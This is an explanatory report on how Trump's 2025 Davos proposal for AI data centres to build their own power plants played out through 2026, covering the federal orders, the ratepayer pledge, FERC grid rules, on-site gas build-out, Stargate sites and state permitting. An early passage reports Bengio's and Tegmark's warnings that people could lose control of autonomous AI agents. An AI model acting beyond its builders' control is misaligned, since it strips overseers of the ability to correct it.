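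Francis was most concerned about what he called the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. He warned that people who think this way often put efficiency above human dignity. He did not count a technology as progress if it created or worsened inequality and conflict, and he wanted everyone from families to international organisations to help direct AI towards the common good. Trump spoke the same day and treated AI as a race between countries, with slow permits as an obstacle to winning it.

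AI was a major subject elsewhere at the meeting. In *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025), Digital Watch counted 75 sessions on AI and digital technology. It concluded that speakers had largely moved on from the danger of human extinction, a prominent topic in 2023, to nearer problems such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. According to its session summaries, however, the older worry still came up in a debate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that humans could lose control of it, while Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, emphasised the benefits. In a different session, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worried that AI would strengthen authoritarian governments.

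Bengio repeated his warning in a CNBC podcast he recorded in Davos with Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. According to the CNBC article in Newsio's *‘Dangerous proposition’* (2025), both said building such AI as "agents", systems that act on their own, could be dangerous because the builders might lose control of them.

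Neither Bengio nor Tegmark seems to have commented on Trump's speech, and there is little sign that other AI safety or policy researchers did. The speech contained few new policies for them to discuss. The following Monday, Nvidia's market value fell by $600 billion because of a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was a bigger story for AI analysts.

*Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), a comment that the British policy institute Chatham House published two weeks after Davos, covered Stargate, the repeal of Biden's AI order and DeepSeek, but not the speech. It warned that power over technology was shifting to private companies. It also noted that OpenAI had asked for new energy supplies for data centres, and that the company's policy proposals seemed to have shaped Stargate. It predicted that the United States would lose interest in international work on AI safety,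 and urged Britain and the European Union to take the lead at a summit in Paris that February.

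## What became of the plan by December 2026?

By December 2026 many AI companies were building power plants beside their data centres, as Trump had proposed, but no federal rule required it and most of the approvals came from states. About 4.9 gigawatts of on-site gas power was running, out of more than 115 gigawatts that developers had announced. In January 2025 Trump had presented companies' own power plants as a way to build faster, but by October 2026 he was demanding that they generate their own electricity to keep other people's bills down.

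### Orders and programmes in 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan, the strategy Trump had ordered a few hours after the Davos speech. On electricity, it recommended keeping existing power plants open, sending more power through existing lines, and giving priority to new plants that can run at any hour. These recommendations were for federal agencies and gave no company a permit.

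Trump also signed an order that day that did bind the agencies, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). It covers AI data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and the pipelines, power lines and steadily running power plants (such as gas, coal and nuclear) that serve them. Trump told agencies to look for exemptions from environmental review and to offer federal land, and told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives. He also cancelled Biden's order on building AI data centres on federal land, though he had said at the Stargate launch that he would keep it.

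This order comes closest to giving the Davos promise legal force. However, it speeds up only federal reviews, which a gas plant on private land may not need.

In September 2025 the Energy Department started a programme called Speed to Power to help large power-line and power-plant projects, and began by asking companies and states which projects needed help. In October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write a national rule for connecting users larger than 20 megawatts to the grid. By then most of the government's effort was going into the public grid, although Trump had told companies they could do without it.

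### Trump returns to Davos

On 16 January 2026 the White House and a group of governors urged PJM, the eastern grid operator, to hold an emergency auction in which technology companies would pay for 15-year contracts supporting about $15 billion of new power plants. Their request had no legal force, because PJM answers to the federal energy regulator, FERC, not to the president or the governors. PJM announced plans for an extra purchase of its own the same day.

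Trump spoke at Davos in person five days later. According to the official transcript, *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the World Economic Forum* (2026), he again said that on-site power plants were his idea. He also said the country had needed more than double its current energy "just to take care of the AI plants". That is closer to his 2024 claim to Musk, which was about AI alone, than to what he said at Davos in 2025.

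He was also specific about speed this time, saying he had promised companies approval within two weeks, or three for nuclear plants. He had left nuclear power out of his 2025 answer, and now said that he used to dislike its risks but had come to think it very safe. Three weeks is not a realistic time to approve a reactor. In May 2025 Trump had ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and even that was a large cut in review time.

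Trump also claimed that the companies' power plants together amounted to more than any country was building. Seven weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that data centres worldwide had two gigawatts of on-site gas power running and about 7.5 under construction. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024.

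### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new electricity supply their data centres need, and to pay for the grid upgrades they cause. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities, under which they would pay for the power set aside for them whether or not they used it. During shortages, they would make their backup generators available.

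A company can keep this pledge without an on-site power plant, because paying for a new plant 200 miles away and taking electricity from the grid still counts as buying new supply. Compared with what Trump described at Davos, the pledge is therefore looser about where the electricity comes from but stricter about who pays.

The pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. State regulators approve most of the rates that utilities charge, so the promise becomes enforceable only when a state or a utility writes it into a rate or a contract. Ohio had already done this. Under rules that took effect in July 2025, a data centre served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay, for 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity it requests, even if it uses less. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) found that the rules cut the proposed demand on the utility's list from more than 30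 gigawatts to 13, evidently because many developers were unwilling to commit to paying for the electricity.

Trump expanded the ratepayer protection pledge on 23 July 2026. *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* (Merino, 2026) reported nearly 200 new signatories, while *Trump administration touts more support for reducing datacenter power costs* (Pineda, 2026) reported more than 200. Congress was working that same week on bills to make similar protections law, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026).

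Trump spoke about the pledge that day at Environmental Protection Agency headquarters. He told the companies that each was "essentially becoming a utility" and they needed double the country's electricity, "maybe even more than that". Kaloi (2026), in *Trump Pushes ‘Absolutely Incredible’ Data Centers Across US*, also quotes him saying "I came up with the idea". Trump added that nobody had explained to him why data centres need so much electricity, and that he had not cared much.

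### FERC works on the grid

FERC's orders, unlike the pledge, are binding. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to write clear rules for data centres that connect beside a power plant, which PJM had lacked during the dispute over Amazon's site at Susquehanna. On 18 June 2026 it voted unanimously to make the six regional grid operators it regulates change their rules so that large users can connect faster. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the June decision fell short of what the administration had wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

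Trump told companies at Davos that they could avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, whereas FERC's June order is meant to shorten the wait. If FERC succeeds, fewer companies will have a reason to pay extra for their own turbines. It is too early to know whether it will, and BloombergNEF found most of the grid-connection policies it reviewed in 17 markets too new to judge. The order leaves out most of Texas, which runs its own grid largely outside FERC's authority and has more planned on-site power than any other state.

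### From an offer to a demand

On 21 October 2026 Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that large new data centres "are mandated by me to make their own electricity". He said they would also have to give or sell any excess to the local community or the grid, which would help prevent price increases. Quasim (2026) reports in *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers* that he also suggested paying a "dividend" to communities or their residents to make data centres popular.

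News outlets disagreed about how seriously to take the word "mandated". Tom's Hardware's *Trump announces mandate forcing AI data centers to pay energy dividends* described the post as a call to companies, despite its headline. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity* (2026), also wrote that Trump had "called for" companies to do this. No executive order or regulation seems to have followed by early December. Trump did not name a law that would let him impose such a requirement, and it is hard to think of one.

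The post also reversed part of the original offer, because a data centre needs a grid connection to sell spare electricity to its neighbours.

Public opposition probably explains much of the change. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 54% opposed a nuclear power plant. In an Emerson College poll in July, 63% of voters opposed data centres in their communities. That month New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, which it did for one year. Trump at first argued with opponents, writing in August that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to stay "backwards and poor". By October, two weeks before the midterm elections, he was telling companies to pay the communities. Amazon and Meta had each recently promised at least $1 billion to communities that host their data centres.

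On-site power spares other customers the cost of new power lines, but it would not fully protect household bills, because the plants burn the same gas that about 60% of American households use for heating and cooking. Matthias Fripp of the research group Energy Innovation warned that the extra demand could raise gas prices and possibly electricity prices, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

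### How much companies have built

The most detailed counts come from Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects through permits, company filings and satellite images. In June 2026, *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, counted 59 data centres that planned their own power plants. In the autumn, Cleanview counted more than 100 plants, according to Newsroom America.

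| Gigawatts of on-site power | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Under construction | 1.1 | 15.8 |
| Permitted or only announced | 85.8 | about 94 |
| Total | about 89 | more than 115 |

Part of the rise in construction comes from a change in how Cleanview counts capacity. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, wrote that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, but the published figures differ by a factor of 14. Between those figures, Cleanview began tracking each turbine and engine separately. Operating capacity is the most reliable figure, and it at least nearly doubled in four months.

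Even so, the on-site plants fall far short of Trump's claims. Doubling US electricity would take about 490 gigawatts of extra average output, and these plants could supply 1% of that if they ran constantly. Everything developers have announced would supply less than a quarter, and they probably won't build it all. BloombergNEF, which uses a wider definition, counts 165 gigawatts of gas power proposed alongside US data centres, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) cautions that the figure is not a forecast.

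Nearly all the plants use gas. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) cites Cleanview's estimate that about 46% of off-grid data centres plan to use simple gas turbines and 34% piston engines. Most of the others will use more efficient turbines or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Five makers of gas turbines, engines and fuel cells supply 94% of the equipment that Thomas identified, so coal, which Trump had suggested, has played little part. BloombergNEF says renewables have played "an extremely limited role", because they need more land and cannot run on demand.

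Developers have chosen the machines they can get soonest over the most efficient ones, which increases emissions. Some have bought truck-mounted generators or refurbished Boeing 747 engines, and one ordered turbines worth $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. BloombergNEF estimates that the announced US plants would emit 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year if companies built them all. That is 152 million tonnes more than if the same data centres used the grid.

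Many companies see their plants as a way to get power until they can join the grid. Amazon plans a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant in West Texas, possibly the largest ever built in the United States, for a data centre that will start with no grid connection. An Amazon spokesperson told Thomas (2026), for *Scoop*, that the company had designed the site to join the grid later. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's plant and one that the oil company Chevron is building nearby for Microsoft could together produce more than 10 gigawatts, enough to power New York City on a hot summer day.

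The grid still supplied most US data centres in June 2026, as Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) noted in *US Grid Constraints*. The researchers, who work for the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, expect on-site plants to power well over half of the new data centres that open from 2028.

### Stargate at Abilene

Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, which Ellison described at the White House launch, is designed to use about 1.2 gigawatts. The developer, Crusoe, finished ten gas turbines there in January 2026, totalling 360 megawatts, or 30% of the full site's needs. Thermal images in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* (Simon, 2026) show one of them running in late March.

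Crusoe ordered those ten turbines in December 2024, a month before Trump's speech. It ordered 19 more in June 2025, which would bring the total to nearly one gigawatt if they all go to Abilene. The site also has a grid connection, but it was not yet at full capacity in mid-2026. Thomas explains that the turbines let OpenAI start large training runs before the connection is complete. A power cut during training costs money, but the company can restart from a saved copy of the model. Once the grid supply proves reliable, the turbines can serve as backup. Abilene thus fits Trump's idea of building a power plant next to the data centre, but not his idea of doing without the grid.

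Two later Stargate sites depend more heavily on their own power, and both have had trouble with state governments. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI plan 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which they chose over turbines partly because residents objected to the turbines' pollution. The state then blocked the pipeline that was to supply the gas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed the site as under construction in September 2026. Texas granted a permit for 620 gas engines at the Frontier site on 19 November, after pausing such approvals for two months. The engines will have a capacity of almost 2.6 gigawatts (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*).

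It is harder to say how much of the $500 billion the partners have spent, because they do not seem to have published a total, either for Abilene or overall. In September 2025 OpenAI said that Stargate's sites came to nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years.

### Did Washington cause the boom?

Developers announced 92% of the capacity in Cleanview's June count after the start of 2025, so the timing seems to favour Trump. But Musk's company xAI had already trucked gas generators to Memphis in June 2024, and it had its first AI chips running there by early September. Thomas thinks this example may have been a key reason other companies did the same.

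They also had a strong commercial motive. A grid connection in northern Virginia can take seven years, and the queue of large users waiting to join the Texas grid grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 by November 2025. A one-gigawatt AI data centre can earn $10–12 billion a year, so opening three years early brings in at least $30 billion in extra revenue, far more than the added cost of an inefficient power plant. Companies therefore had reason to build their own plants without Trump's suggestion.

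The wider move back to gas also began before Trump returned to office. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) found that announcements of new fossil-fuel plants had been rising since 2022. They attribute the shift to federal policy and expected growth in demand. A law Trump signed in July 2025 may also have helped by letting companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment from taxable income in the first year.

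State governments had a more direct effect on how fast companies could build. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants, with no public hearing. Simon found that Texas let data centres start up thousands of new sources of pollution without public notice or environmental review. By November 2026, the state had issued permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power, more than a fifth of the total developers had announced nationwide. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor that month, said during her campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until Texas had new safeguards.
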